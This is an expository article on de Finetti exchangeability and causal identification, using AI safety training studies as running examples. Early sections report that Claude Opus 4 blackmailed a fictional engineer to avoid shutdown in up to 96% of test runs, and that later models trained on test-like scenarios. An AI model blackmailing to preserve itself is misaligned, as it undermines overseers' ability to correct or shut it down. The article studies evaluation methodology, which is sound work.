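# De Finetti exchangeability and causal effects: can it justify treating interventions on and by AI systems as unconfounded?

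## Causal effects, confounding and the question about AI systems

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how an outcome would differ if someone acted one way rather than another. Observations are exchangeable, a concept due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, when relabelling them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Both ideas are relevant when someone wants to use records of past cases to predict the result of an action. In a typical case involving AI systems, a developer applies a safety intervention to some of its models, these models then misbehave less often than the others, and the developer wants to know whether the intervention caused the improvement.

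One of Anthropic's tests places a Claude model in a fictional dilemma where blackmailing an engineer would save it from shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score, meaning it never blackmails. Anthropic had revised its safety training in between, but it had changed other things too. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), mentions further improvements to the training data, training environments and rewards. It also reports that two of the later models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios resembling the test. All these changes together produced the drop from 96% to zero, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

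The same researchers also trained one model, Claude Sonnet 4, further on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a temptation much like those in the tests. Misaligned actions, averaged over three tests, fell from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This comparison is far better evidence about causation than the contrast between Opus 4 and its successors, because the starting model stayed the same and only the added data varied.

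### How developers train models

A large language model is a program built around billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at some task, at first the task of predicting text. A *training run* is one execution of a training procedure, and it yields one model. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the name "training recipe" to everything a developer controls in a run, from the architecture and the data to the random seeds. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It settles such matters as the weights with which a run begins and the order in which the data arrive. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce two different models, and the difference can matter for safety, as the title of *Identically Trained Language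 Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) records. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.)

Training usually has several stages. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and a shorter "midtraining" stage added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. These two stages produce a base model. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, more targeted set of data. Here it used some two million example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The four models differed only in what their pretraining and midtraining data contained about AI. For one of them, about 1% of this data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. That base model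 chose the misaligned option on 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for the model with ordinary data. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which partly explains why the study compared only four models.

A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model at one point in a training run. Developers use checkpoints to test a model during training, to resume a run, or to branch off in a new direction. Tice and colleagues, for example, branched their baseline from a checkpoint that an earlier project had produced. A *model version* is what a developer releases under a name, such as Claude Opus 4 or Claude Opus 4.5. Successive versions tend to differ in many parts of the training recipe at once, so it is hard to tell which part caused a given change. The same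 difficulty arises between a public base model and the "instruct" model that its developer made from it. According to *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), comparing those two cannot identify which component of the recipe was responsible. A *deployment* is the use of a version in some setting, with its own users, standing instructions, tools and monitoring. One version can have many deployments.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

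A *unit* is something that may or may not receive an intervention, and the index $i = 1, \dots, n$ numbers the units. In Tice and colleagues' study, the units are training runs. The *treatment* $Z_i$ equals 1 if unit $i$ received the intervention and 0 if it did not, for instance a run with or without the documents about well-behaved AI. The *outcome* $Y_i$ is the result measured afterwards, such as the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option. A *covariate* $X_i$ is a feature fixed before the treatment, such as the size of the model or the month in which its training began. The unit's record is $W_i = (X_i, Z_i, Y_i)$.

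Other studies use different units. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) concerns trials in which the units are people and the treatment is access to an AI system. What a study can show depends on its choice of unit. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* cover eight wordings of the prompt, so they measure how consistently one model answers, not how much a second run with a new seed would differ from the first.

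Each unit has two *potential outcomes*: $Y_i(1)$, the outcome it would have with the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$, the outcome it would have without it. For a run with the extra documents, $Y_i(1)$ is the misalignment rate that the researchers measured, and $Y_i(0)$ is the rate the same run would have produced on ordinary data. Nobody can observe both, so Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the framework as treating causal inference as a missing-data problem. An assumption called consistency, $Y_i = Y_i(Z_i)$, links the potential outcomes to the data: the observed outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment actually received. Consistency presupposes that the treatment is one definite thing. "Safety training on refusals" does not seem to be, since in Anthropic's experiment one set of refusal transcripts brought the rate down to 15% and another to 3%.

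The effect on a single unit, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, is out of reach in nearly all cases, so most studies aim at the *average effect*,

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

for example the mean change in the misalignment rate over all runs that a developer might make with a given recipe. An average can hide a good deal. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has an invented family of twenty in which a heart transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. The average effect is exactly zero. A safety intervention that improves some models and harms as many others, by the same amount, would look just as inert.

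### Confounding and what removes it

A *confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome, $Z \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$. König and colleagues give calendar time as a prominent example in AI research. Newer families of models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but this may not be due to their newer architectures, because over the same years developers increasingly tuned their training data to resemble the benchmark tasks. The date of training is therefore correlated with the architecture and, through the data, with the score.

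The error can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 older models, which misbehave in 40% of tests, and 100 newer ones, which misbehave in 10%. Staff apply a safety intervention that has no effect to 80 of the newer models and 20 of the older ones. The treated models then misbehave in 16% of tests on average, and the untreated ones in 34%. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that the intervention reduced misbehavior by 18 percentage points.

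The remedy in this example is to compare treated and untreated cases separately among newer and older models. Both rates are 10% among the newer models and 40% among the older ones, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. This remedy works if three conditions hold.

*Ignorability* means that, among units with the same covariates, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

$$Y_i(z) \perp Z_i \mid X_i \quad \text{for } z = 0, 1.$$

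Many authors say "unconfounded" instead. The condition holds in the example if the staff's choice within each age group was unrelated to how a model would behave. It fails if the staff favoured models that already seemed docile and nobody recorded that impression.

*Positivity* means that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment, $0 < \Pr(Z_i = 1 \mid X_i = x) < 1$. If the staff had treated all the newer models, there would be no untreated newer models to compare them with.

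*No interference* means that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, $Y_i(z_1, \dots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)$. Developers would break this condition if they used text from a treated model to train an untreated one. König and colleagues point out that the condition is also hard to defend when the units are single documents within one training run, since training on one document changes the weights later used to process all the others.

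An effect is *identified* when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Given consistency and the three conditions above, the average effect is identified, and the argument is short. For the treated half of the contrast,

$$E[Y(1)] = E_X\{E[Y(1) \mid X]\} = E_X\{E[Y(1) \mid Z=1, X]\} = E_X\{E[Y \mid Z=1, X]\}.$$

The first step averages over the covariates. The second uses ignorability: within a covariate group, the treated units are representative of the whole group. The third uses consistency to put the observed outcome in place of the potential one, and positivity ensures that there are treated units in each group to average over. The same steps work for $Y(0)$, so that

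$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E_X\{E[Y \mid Z=1, X] - E[Y \mid Z=0, X]\}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed by counting. For the 200 models it gives $\tfrac12(10\% - 10\%) + \tfrac12(40\% - 40\%) = 0$. The argument depends mainly on ignorability, which ordinary records cannot confirm because it concerns potential outcomes that nobody observed.

Random assignment ensures ignorability by design. If a coin toss decides which models receive the intervention, its result is independent of everything that preceded it, including each model's potential outcomes and its age and docility, whether or not anyone recorded them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that randomisation can also guarantee positivity.

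This protection holds on average over the assignments the coin could have produced. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, stress that randomisation describes how treatment is assigned, not the resulting groups, which may still be unequal. If a developer has two older and two newer models and treats two at random, there is a one in three chance that both treated models are the same age, so that age and treatment coincide completely. With ten of each and ten treated, the chance is about one in 92,000. Greenland and Robins call the leftover imbalance confounding too, while much of the statistical literature reserves that word for the assignment mechanism. Either way, the imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, and confidence intervals account for it, but this is little help to a developer who can afford only four training runs.

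### Two meanings of exchangeability, two kinds of intervention

De Finetti's exchangeability applies to whole records, and means that the probability of the list $W_1, \dots, W_n$ stays the same when the labels $1, \dots, n$ are shuffled. A theorem of de Finetti's connects this symmetry with learning from frequencies. In epidemiology and most of causal inference, the same word means that the treated and untreated groups are comparable, so that one would expect the same results if they had swapped treatments. König and colleagues use it in this sense, and their formal definition, $Y(z) \perp Z$, is ignorability without covariates. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, observe that writers on causal inference have rarely used the term in its original sense, and they set out to reconnect the two meanings.

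The argument moves from de Finetti's meaning of exchangeability to the epidemiologists'. Someone who knows nothing that sets one training run apart from another judges their records exchangeable. They can then soundly use past frequencies among treated runs to predict the next treated run, and past frequencies among untreated runs to predict the next untreated one. But taking the difference between the two frequencies as the effect of the treatment also requires the treated and untreated runs to be comparable, which is a further symmetry. In the example of the 200 invented models, the 18-point difference is still spurious even when the records are in random order and their labels carry no information.

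"AI systems' interventions" is also ambiguous. It can mean interventions that people apply to AI systems, such as safety training, a filter on the data or a monitor in deployment. For example, *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises checks such as verification or screening at points within an AI agent's work, and finds that their effects vary a good deal with the agent's action and situation. The phrase can also mean interventions that an AI system chooses, as when an agent decides which conversations to pass to a human reviewer or which training runs should get a new data mix.

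The two cases differ in who or what sets the value of $Z$, not in who produces the content of the treatment. In one of the Anthropic experiments, Claude drafted and rewrote the training examples, and the resulting model's misalignment rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the final rewriting step. An AI system wrote the treatment, but people decided which model received it.

Human choices often confound comparisons. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) models usage records in which an unobserved state of the user affects both the choice of language model and the outcome, as might happen if people with harder problems chose the stronger model. When an AI agent chooses, it may respond to features of a conversation that nobody recorded in $X$. If those features also predict the outcome, ignorability given $X$ fails in the same way.

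## De Finetti exchangeability and the representation theorem

De Finetti's exchangeability describes the opinion of someone who is about to see a list of results. Take a developer who trains ten models with the same recipe and ten different seeds, and then puts each model through one safety test. Let $Y_i = 1$ if model $i$ fails and $Y_i = 0$ if it passes. How probable is it that the second model fails and the other nine pass? If the developer knows nothing that sets the second run apart from the seventh, a lone failure in the seventh run should be exactly as probable. The outcomes are *exchangeable* when this holds for every pattern of results and every reshuffling of the labels:

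$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_{\rho(1)}, \dots, y_{\rho(n)})$$

for every permutation $\rho$ of the numbers $1, \dots, n$, where $p(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the probability that the first model's outcome is $y_1$, the second's is $y_2$, and so on down the list. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite set of its members is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the definition means that the probability of a pattern depends only on how many failures it contains, and not on where they fall. The same definition applies to whole records $W_i$.

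### Independence and identical distribution

Statisticians more often assume that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each outcome has the same probabilities, and knowing some outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Any i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the reverse is false. Suppose the developer thinks the recipe produces failures at a rate of either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. Each model then has a 30% probability of failing. The probability that the first two models both fail is $\tfrac12(0.1^2) + \tfrac12(0.5^2) = 13\%$, whereas independence would make it 9%. After one failure, the developer should therefore give the next model a failure probability of $0.13/0.30$, or about 43%, because the first failure is evidence for the higher rate. The labels still make no difference, so the outcomes are exchangeable but not independent.

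This dependence allows the developer to learn. If the developer were certain that the rate was 30%, the outcomes would be independent, and even nine failures in a row would leave the forecast for the tenth model at 30%. According to Craiu, Gong and Meng's *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), de Finetti adopted "exchangeable" to replace the older phrase "independent events of unknown probability", which he thought a misnomer. The two-rate example supports his view, since the outcomes are independent only for someone who knows the rate.

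Exchangeable outcomes are always identically distributed, but identically distributed outcomes aren't always exchangeable. Suppose three models each fail with probability 30%, where the second is a copy of the first and the third comes from an unrelated run and fails independently of them. The first two models fail together with probability 30%, but if the second and third swap labels, that probability drops to 9%. Exchangeability requires the same joint probabilities for every pair of units, every triple, and so on up to the whole list.

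### The theorem for yes-or-no outcomes

In the two-rate example the developer's opinion has two layers, a probability for each possible failure rate and independent outcomes given the rate. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has this structure. He presented the result at a congress in Bologna in 1928. If $s = y_1 + \dots + y_n$ is the number of failures in a pattern, there is exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$,

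$$\Pr(Y_1 = y_1, \dots, Y_n = y_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s} (1-\theta)^{n-s} \, d\mu(\theta).$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the pattern when each model fails independently at rate $\theta$. The integral averages this probability over the possible rates, weighted by $\mu$. Mathematicians call such an average a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities and updates them as data come in, $\mu$ is the prior distribution of $\theta$.

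That every such mixture is exchangeable is easy to see, because the right-hand side depends on the pattern only through $s$. The other direction needs an argument, and the most intuitive one goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin. Embed the first $n$ outcomes in a much longer stretch of $N$ outcomes, and suppose that $M$ of the $N$ are failures. By exchangeability, all $\binom{N}{M}$ ways of placing these failures are equally probable, and $\binom{N-n}{M-s}$ of them agree with the given pattern in the first $n$ places. Averaging over the possible values of $M$ gives

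$$\Pr(Y_1 = y_1, \dots, Y_n = y_n) = \sum_{M} \frac{\binom{N-n}{M-s}}{\binom{N}{M}} \Pr(M \text{ failures in } N).$$

The fraction in this formula is the probability of drawing the pattern without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, $M$ of them marked "failure". In a large urn, putting each ball back after drawing it would hardly change this probability. With 300 failures among 1,000 balls, the probability of one particular pattern of three failures in ten draws is 0.2235% without replacement and 0.2224% with replacement. As $N$ grows, the fraction approaches $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$ with $\theta = M/N$, and the distribution of $M/N$ converges to $\mu$.

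The proof also explains what the parameter $\theta$ is. It came in as the share of failures in a longer and longer series, so that

$$\theta = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{Y_1 + \dots + Y_N}{N}.$$

A developer who judges the outcomes exchangeable will reason exactly like someone who believes in a fixed but unknown failure rate, but doesn't need to believe in a hidden "failure propensity" inside the training recipe. $\theta$ is a feature of the sequence of outcomes itself, and the prior is an opinion about what share of models would fail if the training runs went on forever. This mattered to de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief and that there are no objective chances. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) remark in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* that the theorem has historically served as a powerful justification for this subjective view of probability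 within Bayesian statistics.

### Outcomes of any kind

Safety tests often produce scores, and a unit's full record contains covariates and a treatment as well. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to a very broad class of outcomes, including these. What is unknown is then a whole distribution $P$, and

$$\Pr(W_1 \in A_1, \dots, W_n \in A_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i) \, d\mu(P),$$

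where $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are any sets of possible records and the prior $\mu$ ranges over distributions. An infinite exchangeable sequence thus behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Again $P$ is a long-run frequency: the share of records that fall in a set $A$ approaches $P(A)$.

Hewitt and Savage's proof was geometric. A mixture of two exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, so the exchangeable distributions form a convex set, like a filled triangle. The i.i.d. distributions are the corners of that set, and every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of them, just as every point of a triangle is a weighted average of its corners.

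The theorem guarantees that a prior exists but doesn't specify the prior or, as Saarela and colleagues point out, the form of $P$. This matters little for yes-or-no outcomes, because a single number $\theta$ describes $P$ completely. For a continuous score, hardly anyone could write down a prior that reflects their actual beliefs about all possible distributions. Analysts therefore usually restrict $P$ to a familiar family, such as the normal distributions, which is a further assumption that exchangeability doesn't justify.

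### An example: three failures in ten runs

Suppose now that three of the ten models failed, and the developer is about to train an eleventh. A simple choice of prior is the uniform one, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The conditional probability of another failure is the probability of the observed pattern followed by a failure, divided by the probability of the observed pattern:

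$$\Pr(Y_{11} = 1 \mid 3 \text{ failures in } 10) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{4}(1-\theta)^{7} \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{3}(1-\theta)^{7} \, d\theta} = \frac{4!\,7!/12!}{3!\,7!/11!} = \frac{4}{12}.$$

With $s$ failures in $n$ trials, the same calculation gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule of succession. The 33% lies between the observed frequency of 30% and the 50% that the developer would have forecast before seeing any results.

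A more optimistic developer might start from a prior with density proportional to $(1-\theta)^{18}$, which implies an expected failure rate of 5%. After the same ten results, this developer's forecast would be $4/30$, or about 13%. So two people who agree that the runs are exchangeable can see the same data and still make quite different forecasts. The disagreement fades as data accumulate. After 300 failures in 1,000 runs, the forecasts would be 30.0% and 29.5%.

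Neither forecast depends on which runs failed. If the three failures were the eighth, ninth and tenth runs, the uniform prior would still give $4/12$. A developer who would be alarmed by three failures in a row at the end, perhaps because the computing cluster might have begun to malfunction, did not regard the runs as exchangeable.

### Within-group exchangeability

Few people would judge outcomes exchangeable across treated and untreated units, since the treatment is meant to change the outcome. De Finetti proposed a weaker condition for such cases in a 1937 lecture and called it partial exchangeability. Each combination of treatment $z$ and covariate value $x$ defines a cell of units. *Within-group exchangeability* means that, given everyone's treatment and covariates, permuting outcomes within a cell does not change the joint probability of the outcomes.

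If the whole records are exchangeable, then within-group exchangeability follows, because permuting units with the same $z$ and $x$ leaves the treatments and covariates unchanged. The converse is false. If a developer decides in advance to treat the first ten runs and not the next ten, the records are not exchangeable, because a run's label determines its treatment. But the outcomes may still be exchangeable among the treated runs and among the untreated runs.

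For yes-or-no outcomes, and cells that could go on receiving new units forever, the theorem has a version with one failure rate $\phi_{zx}$ per cell. If cell $(z,x)$ contains $n_{zx}$ units, of which $s_{zx}$ fail, then

$$\Pr(Y_1 = y_1, \dots, Y_n = y_n \mid \text{all } z_i, x_i) = \int \prod_{z,x} \phi_{zx}^{\,s_{zx}} (1 - \phi_{zx})^{\,n_{zx} - s_{zx}} \, d\mu(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the full list of rates. With two treatments and two kinds of model, older and newer, there are four rates. Each is the long-run frequency of failure in its own cell.

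The prior $\mu$ covers all the rates jointly, so results in one cell can change the forecast for another. A developer who suspects that the test is very hard for every model will raise all four forecasts after seeing many failures among the older untreated models. If the developer's opinions about the four rates are independent, results in one cell don't change the forecasts for the others. With independent uniform priors, if three of ten newer untreated models and one of ten newer treated models failed, the next newer model fails with probability $4/12$ if it is untreated and $2/12$ if it is treated. These forecasts are for further units that are exchangeable with those already in the cell, and the gap between them is not yet an estimate of the treatment's effect.

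Saarela and colleagues mention two special cases of the formula and consider neither appropriate for causal questions. If all the rates are equal, the outcomes are exchangeable across the whole sequence, and neither treatment nor covariates help predict them. If the rates are exchangeable, the model is hierarchical. Each cell has its own rate, but before seeing data the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one cell than in another. Someone who designed the treatment to reduce failures would normally expect lower failure rates in the treated cells.

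### Why the sequence has to be infinite

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. Red-then-black and black-then-red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of independent draws. Gavalakis and colleagues, who credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis, give a short proof. If the draws were a mixture with a chance $\theta$ of red, the probability of two reds would be $\int \theta^2 d\mu(\theta)$. This must equal zero, so $\theta = 0$ with certainty. The probability of two blacks, $\int (1-\theta)^2 d\mu(\theta)$, must also equal zero, so $\theta = 1$ with certainty, which is a contradiction.

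The reason is that a mixture can never make outcomes negatively correlated, because the covariance of two outcomes equals the variance of $\theta$, which is at least zero. Each failure either raises the expected failure rate or leaves it unchanged. Drawing from a fixed stock does make outcomes negatively correlated, because each red ball drawn leaves fewer red balls behind. If an auditor knows that exactly five of a developer's twenty models fail a test, and three of the first ten examined have failed, the chance that the next one fails is $2/10$. If only one of the ten had failed, the chance would be $4/10$.

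Random assignment with fixed group sizes works in the same way. If a developer picks two of four models at random for treatment, the treatment labels $Z_1, \dots, Z_4$ are exchangeable, but any two of them have a correlation of $-1/3$. The correlation between $n$ exchangeable quantities cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$, because otherwise the variance of their sum would be negative. This bound rises to zero as $n$ grows, so the terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated.

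A long finite sequence comes close to a mixture. Suppose that $k$ outcomes are the first part of an exchangeable sequence of length $n$, and that each outcome has $c$ possible values. Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) contains a proof that the variation distance between the distribution of the $k$ outcomes and the nearest mixture of i.i.d. distributions is at most

$$\frac{2ck}{n}.$$

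A second bound, $k(k-1)/n$, holds however many values are possible. The variation distance here is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so the maximum error in a probability is half of each bound. For ten yes-or-no outcomes out of a possible 1,000, the first bound is $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 10 / 1000 = 0.04$, so treating them as a mixture changes any probability by at most 2 percentage points. With $n = 100$ the error could reach 20 points. With $n = 20$ the bound allows an error of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. For the two-ball urn the second bound is 1, which allows an error of up to 50 points. The bound is exact in this case because any mixture gives the two balls at least a 50% chance of having the same colour, while the true chance is zero.

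Both bounds come from comparing draws with and without replacement. Given the $n$ values but not their order, the first $k$ are draws from an urn without replacement, and putting each ball back makes the draws independent. If all $n$ balls are different, the two procedures differ only when drawing with replacement picks the same ball twice, which happens about 4.4% of the time for ten draws from 1,000 balls. Diaconis and Freedman also showed by example that the rates $k/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$ cannot be improved. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) uses the same work for an urn that is half red and half black, where the gap grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the balls drawn.

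Here $n$ is the length of the series judged exchangeable, which can exceed the number of units observed or in existence because it may include training runs that nobody will ever carry out. A developer that can afford only four runs may still regard them as the first four of 1,000 that it could have made with the same recipe, and the second bound then limits the error to 0.6 points. The auditor with twenty models cannot extend the series this way if the question is about those twenty and there are no others like them. The auditor can still learn from a sample, but should use the urn probabilities directly.

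### A judgement relative to what one knows

Exchangeability is a property of a person's probabilities and depends on what that person knows. Craiu and colleagues say that we treat random quantities as replications of one another when we have no evidence that their distributions differ. The units may still differ a great deal. Suppose a tester picks models at random from a large pool, half of them older models that fail 40% of the time and half newer ones that fail 10% of the time. If the tester can't see the models' ages, each model has a 25% probability of failing and the outcomes are exchangeable. Here $\theta$ is the pool's average failure rate, although no single model fails at that rate.

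Now the tester learns that the third model is a newer one. The tester lowers that model's probability of failing to 10% and keeps the others at 25%, so the outcomes are no longer exchangeable for the tester, even though the models haven't changed. A colleague who doesn't know that the third model is newer can consistently keep treating the outcomes as exchangeable, but will forecast that model's outcome less accurately. Some information doesn't break exchangeability. Learning a model's file name would normally make no difference, and learning some of the outcomes changes the forecast for all the remaining models equally, so those models stay exchangeable with one another.

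The usual fix is to record the relevant fact as a covariate and assume exchangeability only within groups, in this case among models of the same age. Craiu and colleagues apply the same idea to time. Tomorrow is not strictly exchangeable with today, if only because time runs in one direction. When people predict the future from the past, they usually mean that the uncertainty remaining after they use everything they know about how the two differ is exchangeable.

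Saarela and colleagues, citing a standard Bayesian textbook, say that an exchangeable structure is always appropriate once one has included enough relevant information. They add that in causal problems, people often have to rely on prior knowledge alone to decide what counts as enough. Including more information also leaves fewer observations in each group. Five yes-or-no covariates and one yes-or-no treatment make 64 cells, so a developer with twenty training runs would have no data in at least 44 of them, and forecasts for those cells would depend entirely on the prior.

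## Why exchangeable records do not settle a causal effect

The difference between the forecasts for treated and untreated units is not necessarily the effect of the treatment, as two invented models show. The units are conversations with an AI assistant, the treatment is an extra safety instruction, and a conversation fails if the assistant breaks its developer's rules. Half the conversations get the instruction. The developer records only the treatment and the outcome, and finds that 20% of conversations fail with the instruction and 40% fail without it.

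In model A, a coin toss decides which conversations get the instruction, and the instruction cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%. In model B, the instruction does nothing. Half the conversations are hard and fail 50% of the time, and half are easy and fail 10% of the time. Staff add the instruction to 25% of the hard conversations and 75% of the easy ones, and nobody records which are which. The treated conversations are then 25% hard and 75% easy, and the untreated ones are the reverse, so the failure rates are

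$$0.25 \cdot 50\% + 0.75 \cdot 10\% = 20\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.75 \cdot 50\% + 0.25 \cdot 10\% = 40\%.$$

There are four possible records, and each has the same probability under both models:

| Record | Model A | Model B (hard + easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, fails | 10% | 6.25% + 3.75% = 10% |
| Treated, passes | 40% | 6.25% + 33.75% = 40% |
| Untreated, fails | 20% | 18.75% + 1.25% = 20% |
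| Untreated, passes | 30% | 18.75% + 11.25% = 30% |

Under either model, the records are independent draws from this distribution, so they are exchangeable, even for someone who doesn't know which model is true. More data would reveal only the long-run frequencies of the four possible records, which are the same in both models, although the true effect is 20 points in one and zero in the other.

The treatment could even be harmful. Suppose that without the instruction, hard conversations fail 50% of the time and easy ones never fail. Staff give the instruction in 20% of the hard conversations and 80% of the easy ones, and it raises both failure rates by 10 percentage points. The treated conversations then fail at a rate of $0.2 \cdot 60\% + 0.8 \cdot 10\% = 20\%$ and the untreated ones at $0.8 \cdot 50\% = 40\%$, the same as before.

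### A posterior without identification

A Bayesian developer can put prior probabilities on models A and B and update them. After $n$ records $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)}{\Pr(B \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)} = \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_A(w_i)}{p_B(w_i)} = \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)},$$

because every factor in the product equals 1. A developer who begins with even odds still has even odds after a million conversations. The expected effect is then a reduction of 10 points, which is the average of two possibilities and is wrong under both.

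A small experiment would help far more. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each of 200 new conversations, and 20 of 100 treated and 40 of 100 untreated ones fail. Model B now predicts a 30% failure rate in both groups, so these results multiply the odds in favour of model A by

$$\left(\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}\right)^{20} \left(\tfrac{0.8}{0.7}\right)^{80} \left(\tfrac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{40} \left(\tfrac{0.6}{0.7}\right)^{60} \approx 125.$$

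Without an experiment, the developer needs another reason to exclude model B, which amounts to assuming a further symmetry between treated and untreated units.

The same thing happens when the developer considers a whole range of effects. Suppose the instruction changes every conversation's failure rate by the same amount $\tau$, and let $b$ be the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had received the instruction. The records reveal the sum $D = \tau + b$, here $-20$ points, but not how it divides. Model A has $\tau = -20$ and $b = 0$, model B has $\tau = 0$ and $b = -20$, and the harmful version has $\tau = 10$ and $b = -30$. If the developer's priors for $\tau$ and $b$ are independent normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations $s_\tau$ and $s_b$, then with unlimited data the posterior for the effect has

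$$\text{mean } \frac{s_\tau^2}{s_\tau^2 + s_b^2}\, D \quad \text{and standard deviation } \frac{s_\tau s_b}{\sqrt{s_\tau^2 + s_b^2}}.$$

With both prior standard deviations at 10 points, the posterior mean is $-10$ and the 95% interval runs from about $-24$ to $+4$. A colleague who trusts the staff's choices more and sets $s_b$ to 2 points gets a mean of $-19$ and an interval from about $-23$ to $-15$. Unlike developers who disagree only about a failure rate, these two will never agree, however much data they collect. The second interval is narrower only because the colleague assumed less bias. Bayes's theorem gives a posterior whether or not the effect is identified, so a reader who sees only the interval can't tell whether the data or the assumption made it narrow.

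### Inference to a further unit

If the staff carry on as before, the next conversation to which they add the instruction has a 20% probability of failing under both model A and model B. If the developer instead decides to add the instruction to every conversation, the probability that a conversation fails is 20% under model A and 30% under model B.

So the developer has to ask which past units the new one resembles, and in what respect. Lindley and Novick (1979) built an account of statistics around this question in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1981. They described inference as moving from data on a set of units to statements about another unit. They complained that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore the link to the new unit, which they thought a judgement of exchangeability supplies.

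One of their examples is a medical test on 100 patients. Of the 20 who have a disease, 16 test positive, and so do 24 of the 80 who don't. If a new patient is exchangeable with these 100 in both disease and test result, a positive test means a 40% chance of disease, since 16 of the 40 positives had it. But the new patient may come from another city, where the disease is more or less common. Then it may be reasonable to judge the patient exchangeable only in the test result, given disease status. The data still supply the 80% detection rate and the 30% rate of false alarms, but the developer of a forecast must get the local frequency of the disease from elsewhere. If it is 5%, Bayes's theorem gives

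$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.05}{0.8 \cdot 0.05 + 0.3 \cdot 0.95} \approx 12\%.$$

The data are identical in the two cases, but the right answers are 40% and 12%. Lindley and Novick concluded that a data set has no unique analysis, because the analysis depends on the unit it will be applied to.

### Simpson's paradox and its two readings

Their best-known example concerns 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. The figures are numbers of recoveries:

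| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The treatment looks 10 points better for patients as a whole, but 10 points worse among men and among women. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The reversal occurs because men recover more often whether or not they are treated, and they make up 75% of the treated group but only 25% of the untreated one. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women. Model B has the same structure, with easy conversations in place of men, but its gap disappears within each group instead of reversing.

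Should a doctor treat a new patient whose sex is unknown? Lindley and Novick judge the patient exchangeable with the others in recovery, given treatment and sex. If $q$ is the probability that the patient is a man, the chance of recovery is

$$0.6q + 0.2(1-q) \ \text{ with treatment and } \ 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) \ \text{ without it.}$$

The second expression is 10 percentage points higher for any $q$. The overall rates of 50% and 40% come from using $q = 0.75$ in the first expression and $q = 0.25$ in the second, but the doctor's decision can't change the new patient's sex, so $q$ must be the same in both. With $q = 0.5$, the chances are 40% and 50%, so the doctor should withhold the treatment.

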